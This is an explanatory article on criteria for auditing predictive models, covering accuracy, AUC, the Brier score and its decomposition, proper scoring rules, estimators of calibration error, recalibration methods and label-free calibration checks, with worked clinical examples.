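# Audit criteria for predictive models and the hidden defects they miss

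## What does an audit of a predictive model check, and what do accuracy, AUC and the Brier score show?

A predictive model is a rule that turns facts about a case into a score, usually the probability of an outcome such as a patient's death in hospital, a borrower's missed repayment or a defendant's new arrest. Models range from short formulas with a few weights to neural networks. In medicine alone, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19. Hospitals routinely use very few of them. Collins and colleagues attribute this partly to poor testing, because often nobody has fairly measured how well a model predicts outcomes for its intended patients.

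In an audit, someone such as a hospital's data team, a lender's risk department or a regulator checks a model against stated criteria to judge whether it is fit for use. The auditor runs the model on cases whose outcomes are already known (the audit data) and compares its scores with those outcomes. If the results are good enough, the auditor issues a certificate, which here means only a claim that the model meets the criteria. The usual criteria are accuracy (how often the model classifies a case correctly), AUC (how well it ranks cases) and calibration (whether its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs). The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number.

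### How a score becomes a decision

To use a predicted probability to make decisions, someone has to set a threshold and act on every case at or above it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The surgeon plans an extensive cancer operation if the probability is at or above the threshold, and a conservative one otherwise.

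Clinical guidance often recommends a 10% risk threshold for ADNEX. A surgeon who follows it accepts up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour, and so treats the benefit of a needed operation as nine times the harm of a needless one. For a threshold t, the ratio of harm to benefit is t/(1 − t). Clinicians from different countries named thresholds for ADNEX from 5% (19 needless operations per needed one) to 40% (three for every two). The threshold is a medical judgement about harms and benefits, and Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing it by picking the value that optimises a statistic.

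### Audit data and the population behind them

An audit should test a model on data that was not used to fit it. Collins and colleagues showed why using the records of 20,207 trauma patients. They repeatedly fitted a model to predict death within 28 days, on samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. They then tested each version on the same patients used to fit it, measuring performance by AUC, where 0.5 means ranking no better than chance and 1 means perfect ranking. The model's AUC in the full data was 0.815. In the smallest samples, it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was much too high on average.

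Resampling methods such as cross-validation, which repeatedly hold back part of the data for testing, largely remove this optimism. But they estimate performance only in the population the data came from. For any other population, the auditor needs external validation, which tests the finished model on data from another place or period.

Even a good external result applies only to the place and period of the test. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over that period, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The formula did not change, but patients were older by the end, and surgeons may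 have become more willing to operate as anaesthesia and aftercare improved.

Geography can matter as much. When researchers tested a model of covid-19 deaths in 24 cohorts from 16 countries, the 95% prediction interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths in a new cohort ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting that model could therefore expect anything from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many. Saying only that a model "is validated" omits what a new user most needs to know, so a certificate has to name the population, setting and period of its audit data.

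### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will have a complication, so the base rate (the share of cases in which the outcome occurs) is 10%. Two models predict each patient's risk. The flat model gives everyone 10%. The two-level model gives 40% to 200 patients, 80 of whom have the complication, and 2.5% to the other 800, 20 of whom have it.

Any threshold sorts the patients into four cells. True positives (TP) have the event and score at or above the threshold; false negatives (FN) have the event and score below it. False positives (FP) and true negatives (TN) are the patients without the event, above and below the line. From the four counts come three common measures:

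accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

At a threshold of one half, the flat model puts all 1,000 patients below the line. This is correct for 900 and wrong for 100, so its accuracy is 90%, its specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is zero. The two-level model has the same accuracy and sensitivity, because its highest score is 40% and every patient again falls below the threshold. Accuracy at this threshold therefore doesn't distinguish a model that contains only the base rate from one that identifies the fifth of patients in whom four fifths of the complications occur.

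Lowering the threshold to 10% makes the two-level model flag 200 patients, which gives 80 true positives, 120 false positives, 20 false negatives and 780 true negatives. Sensitivity rises from zero to 80%, specificity drops to 87%, and accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. Accuracy falls even though the model has become useful, because it counts a missed complication and a false alarm the same, whereas anyone who chose a threshold of 10% thinks the miss nine times as bad. The problem grows with rarer events. If one patient in a hundred has the complication, a model that never predicts it is 99% accurate.

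In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX with a 10% threshold correctly flagged 414 of the malignant tumours (a sensitivity of 95%) and wrongly flagged 164 of the 460 benign ones (a specificity of 64%). Its accuracy was 79%, which doesn't show that only 20 of its 184 errors were missed cancers.

### AUC

The AUC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, with ties counting as half:

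AUC = P(score of a case with the event > score of a case without) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

In the example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Under the flat model every pair is a tie, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. Under the two-level model, 80 × 780 = 62,400 pairs are in the right order and 20 × 120 = 2,400 are in the wrong order. The remaining 25,200 are ties, which count as half and add 12,600. The AUC is therefore 75,000 / 90,000, or 0.83. AUC stands for "area under the curve" because the same number is the area under a plot of sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold.

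Some researchers call the AUC misleading when the event is rare, because a model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms for each true one. Van Calster and colleagues reject this criticism in the 2024 review, arguing that the AUC measures ranking, which does not depend on the base rate or on how harmful each kind of error is. That seems right, but they accept that because the AUC ignores the harm from errors, no value is high enough to guarantee that a model is useful.

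AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model with a high AUC can also give very wrong probabilities. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, no woman would reach the 10% threshold, but the AUC would still be 0.91. EuroSCORE had a milder version of this problem in practice. Over a decade, its predictions drifted to more than twice the actual death rate, while its AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

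The AUC also depends on how varied the patients are, since people who resemble each other are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite a median AUC for 104 cardiovascular models of 0.76 in the developers' own data and 0.64 in external data from clinical trials. About a third of the drop occurred because the trial patients were more alike. Comparing AUCs from different datasets is therefore a poor way to choose between models.

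### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if, among the cases given probability p, a share p have the outcome. Both models in the example meet this definition perfectly. The flat model gave 10% to 1,000 patients, of whom 100 had the complication. The two-level model gave 40% to 200 patients, of whom 80 had it, and 2.5% to 800, of whom 20 had it. An auditor can check calibration by counting when there are only one or two distinct scores, but with continuous scores the estimate depends on how the auditor groups or smooths them. Many studies don't report calibration. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a systematic review of models for outcomes of peritonitis (an abdominal infection) in dialysis patients, found complete reporting of calibration for none of the seven models it covered. Calibration also doesn't show that a model is informative. *Reliability,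 Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that calibrated forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to contain much information. The flat model is an extreme case because it gives every patient the same probability.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, coded 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not:

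Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. For the flat model it is (100 × 0.9² + 900 × 0.1²) / 1,000 = 0.09. For the two-level model it is (80 × 0.6² + 120 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.975² + 780 × 0.025²) / 1,000 = 0.0675. So the Brier score distinguishes the two models, unlike calibration or accuracy at a threshold of one half.

To see where the difference comes from, one can split the score into three parts, as the meteorologist Murphy did in 1973. Let f be the observed frequency of the event among the cases that received a given score P, let w be the share of all cases that received that score, and let b be the base rate. Then:

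Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

calibration error = Σ w (f − P)²

resolution = Σ w (f − b)²

outcome uncertainty = b (1 − b)

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter derivation of Murphy's result by comparing three sets of forecasts for the same cases: the forecasts as issued, the recalibrated forecasts (each score replaced by the frequency observed among the cases that received it), and the base rate used as the forecast for every case. Calibration error is the amount by which recalibration lowers the Brier score. Resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the base rate. Outcome uncertainty is the Brier score of the base rate and does not depend on the model.

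The flat model has a calibration error of 0 and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The two-level model also has a calibration error of 0, but its resolution is 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.1)² = 0.0225, so its Brier score is 0.09 − 0.0225 = 0.0675.

Suppose a programming mistake produces a third model by doubling every score of the two-level model, so that 200 patients get 80% and 800 get 5%.

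| | Flat model | Two-level model | Doubled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 10% for all | 40% or 2.5% | 80% or 5% |
| Accuracy at a threshold of one half | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.0325 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0675 | 0.1000 |

The doubled model has a worse Brier score than the flat one, although it separates the patients exactly as well as the two-level model does. An auditor who relied only on the Brier score would reject a good model whose predictions just need to be halved. Relying only on the AUC would mean approving a model that puts 200 patients at twice their real risk. Calibration error can be corrected statistically after the fact, as Zhu and Ebert explain in their notes on forecast verification, but no such correction can raise resolution.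 The flat model gives every patient the same number, so adjusting that number cannot separate them by risk.

Brier (1950) introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, where he warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. Their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities away from the middle of the range, and the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 and 1.

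### What makes a scoring rule proper

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters would adjust their forecasts to suit the scoring system, which he called "playing the system". He wanted a score that a forecaster could improve only by stating an honest probability. He tried his score on ten rain forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. On today's scale, which halves his scores, the forecasts scored about 0.095. Forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored worse, at 0.21, and forecasting "no rain" every time worse still, at 0.30. A forecaster with no skill therefore does better to quote the base rate than to always predict the more common outcome.

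Statisticians now call such a score proper. In the definition of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a scoring rule S is proper if, when outcomes follow the distribution Q, no forecast P has a lower expected score than Q itself:

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite convention, in which higher scores are better, but the idea is the same.

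The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a model gets the lowest expected score only by predicting the true probability. If the true probability is q and the model predicts p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

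Some alternatives to the squared difference, such as the absolute difference, don't give the best expected score to a prediction that matches the true risk. With the absolute difference, a prediction of p for a patient whose true risk is 10% has an expected score of 0.1 + 0.8p. Lower scores are better, so the best prediction would be p = 0, meaning that the event will never happen.

Accuracy is also improper at every threshold except one half. Suppose the two-level model's probabilities are the patients' true risks. At a threshold of 10%, its accuracy is 86%, while a false model that gives everyone a 1% risk reaches 90%. Van Calster and colleagues saw this effect with ADNEX, which they recalibrated because the test data had 23% more malignancies than it predicted. Recalibration improved every strictly proper measure but made accuracy at the 10% threshold markedly worse, because the corrected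 probabilities put more women with benign tumours above the threshold. In expectation, no model can have a higher AUC than the true probabilities, but any distortion of them that keeps patients in the same order has the same AUC.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) describes common errors in interpreting the score. The most consequential for an auditor is comparing scores across populations, which the score's propriety does not justify. In Hoessly's simulations, a model of osteoporosis whose every probability was 0.1 too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, better than the 0.168 of a perfect model of smoking. The scores differ because the outcome is much harder to predict in one population than in the other. If a patient's true risk is 20% instead of 10%, the expected score of a perfect forecast rises by 0.07, while an error of 0.1 in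 the forecast adds only 0.01.

The Brier score also varies by chance. With 300 patients, the perfect osteoporosis model scored between 0.037 and 0.074 in 95% of the simulations, so an auditor who saw 0.064 could not tell whether the model was perfect or biased. Real studies can be this small. Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which a quarter of the studies had about 350 patients or fewer.

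A strictly proper score also does not settle which of two wrong models is preferable. For a patient with a true risk of 10%, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125. The 0% forecast therefore scores better, although a doctor worried about missing the disease might well prefer 25%. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect models differently even with unlimited data.

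### Why no single measure is enough

The doctor in that case cares about the outcome of decisions, which net benefit measures. At a threshold t, net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives weighted by t/(1 − t), the ratio of harm to benefit that the threshold implies. At 10%, the two-level model has a net benefit of 0.08 − 0.12 × 1/9 = 0.067. The flat model puts all 1,000 patients at the threshold, so they are all treated and the net benefit is 0.1 − 0.9 × 1/9 = 0. Treating nobody also gives 0. The doubled model has the same net benefit as the two-level model at this threshold because it flags the same 200 patients. At a threshold of one half, it still flags those 200, but its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12 = −0.04, so using it does more harm than having no model.

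No single one of these numbers captures what the others measure, so reviewers ask for several. The published version of the 2024 review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), examines 32 measures and finds that 17 are proper and clearly measure either statistical performance or the value of decisions. It calls four things essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event.

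All four are prediction-side checks, meaning that the auditor computes them from the inputs, outcomes and predictions in the audit data. A model can do well on every one of them and still have serious defects:

- errors that cancel in an average, so that the model is calibrated overall and wrong for particular kinds of case;
- unfair treatment of a group, even where the model is calibrated within that group;
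- reliance on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the outcome in the audit data for reasons that need not hold elsewhere;
- a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters, such as cost for illness;
- leakage, information in the training or audit data that would not be available when a real prediction is made;
- harmful effects on decisions, which van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed to be possible even when a model ranks patients well or is well calibrated after its introduction.

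## How is calibration measured, and how far can the figure be trusted?

Most models give almost every case a different score, and a single patient with a predicted risk of 13.7% either has the complication or does not. An auditor therefore has to pool cases with similar scores to compare predictions with frequencies, and the pooling can introduce errors.

### Expected calibration error and the binned estimate

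Let Y be the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and f(X) the score that model f gives to a case with features X. The model is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

where the left side is the share of cases with the outcome among all cases that get the same score. The most common summary of a model's departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between the two sides:

ECE = E |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)|

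The doubled model in the previous section predicted a risk of 80% for 200 patients whose real risk was 40%, and 5% for 800 patients whose real risk was 2.5%. Its ECE is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10. Some researchers square the gaps before averaging, as Murphy did, so two papers can report different figures for the same model.

ECE limits how much someone can lose by acting on the scores as if they were true probabilities. Gopalan and Hu (2025) show in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that, in a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, this person loses on average at most twice the ECE compared with the best possible use of the same scores. An ECE of 0.02 therefore caps the average loss at 0.04 for any such decision.

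The definition refers to the whole population, however, and an auditor has only a sample. The usual estimate takes three steps:

1. Sort the n cases into m bins by score. The bins can have equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or hold equal numbers of cases (quantile bins).
2. In each bin, take the difference between the average score and the share of cases with the outcome.
3. Drop the signs, weight each difference by the bin's share of the cases, and add them up.

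binned ECE = Σ (cases in bin / n) × |average score in bin − observed frequency in bin|

*V-ECE* (2026) traces this estimator to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues and notes that it amounts to fitting a histogram to the relation between score and outcome. Like any histogram, it is noisy when the bars are narrow and hides detail when they are wide.

### Noise from small bins, hidden errors in large ones

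Suppose a model's scores all lie very close to 10%, each patient's true risk equals the score, and the auditor splits 1,000 patients into ten quantile bins of 100. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the number of complications in a bin varies by chance around 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and differs from 10 by about 2.4 on average. Because the third step drops the signs, these differences cannot cancel, and the expected ECE is about 0.024 instead of 0. With 100 bins of ten patients it would be about 0.070, and with a single bin about 0.008. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in general, the sampling error grows with the square root of m/n, where m is the number of bins and n the number of patients.

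A perfectly calibrated model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024. An auditor can estimate the ECE such a model would get on a given dataset by simulating outcomes from the audited model's own probabilities and computing the ECE of the simulated data.

The ECEs reported in clinical papers are seldom far above that floor. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compares four models for hospital patients with schizophrenia, and names the one with the lowest ECE, 0.068, as the best calibrated. Its 95% interval is 0.059 to 0.142. The worst of the four has an ECE of 0.118 (0.096 to 0.183). These intervals overlap, so ECE alone is weak grounds for ranking the models. All four estimates lie near the bottom of their intervals, probably because resampling the patients adds noise, which can only raise ECE.

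Wider bins reduce the noise but can hide real errors. Suppose half the cases in a bin have a score of 0.45 and an outcome frequency of 0.55, and the other half have a score of 0.55 and a frequency of 0.45. Every prediction is off by 0.1, but the errors cancel. The bin's average score and overall frequency are both 0.5, so it adds nothing to the ECE. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that anyone estimating ECE must account for both sampling noise and this kind of cancellation. Noise raises the estimate and cancellation lowers it, so an auditor can't assume that the estimate overstates the true error.

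The number of bins can reverse a comparison between models. Lu and colleagues trained versions of a small image-recognition network on different subsets of the same data and plotted calibration error against predictive quality. The trend reversed when they used 2,000 bins instead of 5.

### Can a better estimator solve the problem?

Expected calibration error (ECE) cannot be estimated reliably without assumptions. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a limit for squared ECE. If a model's scores cover some interval around a value c, then for any estimator and any sample size there is a population in which the estimator's average differs from the true value by at least c(1 − c)/2, which is 0.125 at c = 0.5.

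Two imaginary populations show why. In both, every score is close to 0.5 and no two cases have exactly the same score. In the first, every outcome is a fair coin flip, and the squared ECE is close to 0. In the second, the score determines the outcome, but so irregularly that neighbouring scores don't help predict it. The true frequency at each score is therefore 0 or 1, and the squared ECE is about 0.25. Samples from both populations look like coin flips, so an estimator gives about the same answer for both and must be wrong by at least 0.125 for one of them.

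Real models rarely produce anything like the second population. If one assumes that the gap between score and frequency changes fairly smoothly with the score, estimation becomes possible, and Chatterjee and Barber propose an estimator that needs no bins. It sorts the cases by score, multiplies each case's error by its neighbour's, and averages the products:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

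Two neighbours have almost the same score, so they share any systematic error, and the product of their errors includes its square. Their chance errors are independent and average out to zero. Unlike binned ECE, the estimate on average never exceeds the true squared ECE and is zero only for a calibrated model.

It still needs a lot of data. With 1,000 cases, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model has a standard deviation of up to 0.008, the square of a gap of about 0.09. An auditor with 1,000 patients and mid-range scores could easily miss a uniform error of several percentage points.

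### The jump in ECE, and smoother measures

Even with unlimited data, a small change in predictions can change ECE greatly. Suppose half the cases are certain to have the outcome and the other half are certain not to. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If the predictions change to 0.51 for the cases with the outcome and 0.49 for the others, the outcome's frequency is 1 among cases scored 0.51 and 0 among those scored 0.49. Both groups' predictions are then off by 0.49, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.49. Yet the second model is better, because it ranks every case with the outcome above every case without it.

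Binning makes this worse. With ten equal-width bins, predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 fall into different bins and the binned ECE is 0.49, but with eleven, both fall into the middle bin and the ECE is 0.

Gopalan and Hu ask whether someone who measures a large ECE should worry, given that a tiny change to the predictions might remove it. They describe two measures that do not jump. Both start from the fact that one can write ECE as a search for the most damaging weighting of the errors:

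ECE = the maximum of E[w(p)(y − p)] over all functions w with values between −1 and 1

In the example, the worst w is −1 at 0.49 and +1 at 0.51. Smooth calibration error allows only functions with slope at most 1, so w can differ by at most 0.02 between those two scores, and the error is 0.0049. The distance to calibration is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. It is 0.01 here, because moving every prediction back to 0.5 is enough.

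| | Everyone gets 0.5 | 0.49 or 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.2500 | 0.2401 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.49 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0.0049 |
| Distance to calibration | 0 | 0.01 |

The smoother measures are less informative than ECE about decisions. A surgeon with a 10% threshold would operate on everybody under either model. Under the second, a surgeon who knew that a score of 0.49 actually means no risk could have spared every healthy patient. The large ECE reflects that missed opportunity, but the two smoother measures barely do. In general, a smooth calibration error of ε limits the loss only to the order of √ε. Even that limit applies only to people whose decisions do not switch abruptly at a threshold, whereas doctors and lenders usually decide by threshold.

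The distance to calibration can also depend on features of the cases that do not appear in the scores, so an auditor who has only scores and outcomes cannot always distinguish a model at a distance of 0.1 from one at 0.02. Smooth calibration error can be computed quickly and approximates the lowest distance consistent with those data to within a factor of two.

### Measures that do not favour dishonest forecasts

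Noise in small bins also gives forecasters an incentive to misreport risks. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine patients whose true risks are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster reports each patient's true risk. If the auditor groups cases by exact score, every group holds one patient, and the measured ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who reports 50% for everyone puts all the patients in one large group, so the measured ECE reflects only a small sampling error. Reporting 51% for everyone is miscalibrated, but it can still produce a lower measured ECE than honest reporting.

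Hartline and colleagues prove that every calibration measure known before theirs has this problem, including the smooth ones. Replacing all of a model's predictions with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes. A developer who tunes a model to minimise such a measure therefore has a reason to make its predictions less informative.

They call a measure truthful if honest probabilities minimise its expected value, and they constructed the first that is perfectly so. It divides the scores into two bins at a random cut-off q, adds up the errors in each bin, squares the two totals and averages over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. For T cases with predictions r and outcomes y, the averaged two-bin error is

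ATB = average over q of (1/T²) × [(Σ (r − y) over cases with r < q)² + (Σ (r − y) over cases with r ≥ q)²]

The ordinary squared version of binned ECE also squares the total error in each bin, but then divides the square by the number of cases in the bin. This division gives forecasters an incentive to crowd their predictions into fewer bins, because each bin then adds roughly the same amount of noise. Without the division, the expected noise is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the patients, divided by T², where p is each patient's true risk. No choice of predictions can change that sum. The rest of the expected score is the squared bias, which is zero when the predictions are honest.

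ATB improves on the ordinary squared error, but only modestly. For 1,000 patients with risks between one third and two thirds, the ordinary squared error with ten bins would average about 0.0024 for the honest forecaster and 0.00025 for one who always forecasts 50%, so the uninformative forecast scores about ten times better. Under ATB, the honest forecaster averages 0.00024 and the other still averages 0.00025, a difference far too small to detect in a single audit. ATB therefore removes the advantage of uninformative forecasts but barely favours informative ones, so the auditor still needs the Brier score or the AUC to measure how informative a forecast is. ATB figures are also hard to interpret, because even a perfect model has an expected value above zero that depends on the sample size.

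Lu and colleagues extended the approach to models that choose among many classes. In their experiments, the truthful measures ranked the networks in much the same order with 5 bins as with 2,000.

In forecasting over time, a calibration measure's truthfulness conflicts with its usefulness for decisions. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) defines the honest forecast as the probability of the next outcome given everything that has happened so far. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) proved that no measure can simultaneously give a low error to someone who forecasts 50% for fair coins, limit the losses of everyone who acts on the forecasts, and prevent forecasters from gaining much by lying. They found a measure that comes close to doing all three, but it requires the true probabilities to contain some random noise.

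### Van Calster's hierarchy

Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of calibration, and *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) concludes that there seems to be no single right one. Its example is a system in Wisconsin's public schools that predicts whether pupils will graduate on time. The system's probabilities do not match graduation rates, even on average within its three risk categories. But pupils in the "high risk" category do graduate less often than the others, which may be all a school needs to know to decide whom to help first.

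Medical statisticians tend to use a ladder of increasingly strict definitions, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, set out:

- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk equals the overall event rate.
- Weak calibration: in addition, the predictions are neither too extreme nor too timid. The auditor fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the predictions. The slope should be 1, and a slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The intercept should be 0, and a negative one means that the model overestimates risk.
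- Moderate calibration: the model meets the definition behind ECE. The auditor checks it with a smooth curve of observed frequency against predicted risk.
- Strong calibration: the prediction is right for every combination of the predictors' values.

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that each level of calibration implies the levels below it. A lower level does not guarantee a higher one, so a model can have a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 while its calibration curve departs from the diagonal. A model that gives everyone the base rate is moderately calibrated but far from strongly calibrated. Errors can still cancel among patients with the same score (the grouping loss). Multicalibration, which requires calibration in many subgroups, is an attempt to get closer to strong calibration.

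Van Calster and colleagues regard strong calibration as utopian and advise against aiming for it. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a calibration curve, and accept the slope and intercept alone in smaller datasets. They also recommend against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common check that groups patients into risk strata and gives a p-value. The test often misses miscalibration, and when it finds some, the p-value does not show its size or direction.

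A calibration plot or a slope and intercept can show what kind of error a model makes, which a single ECE figure cannot. Researchers developed a model to predict obstructed coronary arteries using data on 5,677 patients from 18 centres, 31% of whom had the disease, and tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The intercept of −1.04 means that on average the model put the odds of disease almost three times too high, even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck. The slope of 0.63 means that its predictions were also too extreme.

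Calibration errors affect who is treated even when a model ranks patients well. In a test on 2 million British patients, two models of cardiovascular risk had nearly identical AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% risk threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206.

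### Why low calibration error is cheap

A developer whose model fails a calibration check can usually fix the calibration figure without changing the model. The standard methods use known outcomes to fit a function that converts the model's scores into new ones.

Platt scaling fits a two-parameter logistic curve. For the doubled model, multiplying the log odds of each prediction by 0.75 and subtracting 1.45 turns 80% into 40% and 5% into 2.5%, which lowers the ECE from 0.10 to 0.

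Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method for neural networks, divides the network's raw outputs by a single fitted constant before converting them into probabilities. This makes all the predictions more cautious or all of them more confident. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can't move a prediction across 50%, so it could not correct the doubled model.

Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases as the score rises. Because it assumes no particular curve, it can correct errors of many shapes, but it needs more data than Platt scaling and gives the same new score to some cases whose original scores differed.

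None of the three methods uses any fact about a case except its score. Patients with the same score before recalibration have the same score afterwards, and the order of patients stays the same, apart from ties. Recalibration does not change the decision mechanism, meaning the features and computations by which the model reaches its score. If a model relies on a misleading cue, the recalibrated version does too. The researchers in Innsbruck also re-estimated the weight of each predictor, which does change the mechanism but takes more data and produces a new model.

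A developer can achieve low calibration error even without a model. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) considers a forecast that always equals the average of N known outcomes. This forecast's expected squared calibration error is at most 1/(4N), so with 1,000 outcomes the typical calibration error is at most about 0.016. Recalibrating a model while keeping the information in its scores is harder, and in the worst case the error shrinks no faster than N to the power −2/3.

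The constant forecast works because the new cases resemble the old ones. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that calibration doesn't require real knowledge even when the new cases differ from the old. They treated forecasting as a game. Every day the forecaster states a probability of rain, an opponent decides whether it rains, and the forecaster sees the result before the next day. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts and results.

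An opponent who controls the weather can make any forecaster who follows a fixed rule badly calibrated. The opponent works out each day's forecast in advance and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It then always rains after low forecasts and never after high ones, so the calibration error is at least 0.5. The forecaster can avoid this by picking each forecast at random, for instance 30% or 60% with equal chances, if the opponent must choose the weather without seeing which one came up. Foster and Vohra proved that, with suitably chosen chances, this method brings stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as one likes on any sequence of outcomes.

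*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a forecaster can be calibrated against any opponent who decides whether it rains. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to a fixed grid, so every strategy of the opponent has a good reply. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single randomised strategy does equally well against all opponents. The proof also shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 days for 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

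This forecaster uses no meteorology, only past forecasts and outcomes, so a good calibration record is no evidence that a forecaster understands what produces the outcomes. The theorem does not apply directly to an ordinary audit, because a fixed model gets no feedback between test cases, but the flat model shows that the same conclusion holds there.

### Checking calibration without outcomes

Outcomes often arrive late or not at all, so researchers have asked how much an auditor can learn from the predictions alone. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) studies models that answer questions posed in words, such as language models asked for the probability that a news item is about sport. An auditor can ask such a model several logically related questions about the same item. If the model gives every item a probability of 0.8 for both "the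 item is about sport" and "the item is not about sport", its answers add up to 1.6, while the true frequencies must add up to 1. The average calibration error over the two questions is therefore at least 0.3, whatever the items are about.

Kato's certificates generalise this argument. An imaginary bettor stakes money against the model's answers and assumes the least favourable outcome for every item. If the bettor still makes a profit on average, the answers cannot all be calibrated, and the profit is a lower bound on the calibration error. In a preregistered study, Kato tested four models on two public collections of texts. One of the eight combinations failed a pilot criterion, and the other seven gave positive certificates, from 0.029 to 0.194, after 170 to 1,580 items. Each certificate was between about half and nine tenths of the corresponding estimate made with the true labels.

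So the method can refute a claim of calibration but never confirm one. It refuted the claim for Jev, a commercial model whose documentation calls it calibrated. Kato reads a certificate of zero only as "not refuted", because a model whose answers are perfectly consistent with each other passes every such check even if they have nothing to do with the truth. A positive certificate also does not identify which answer is wrong. In the example, the model may be right about sport and wrong only about its negation.

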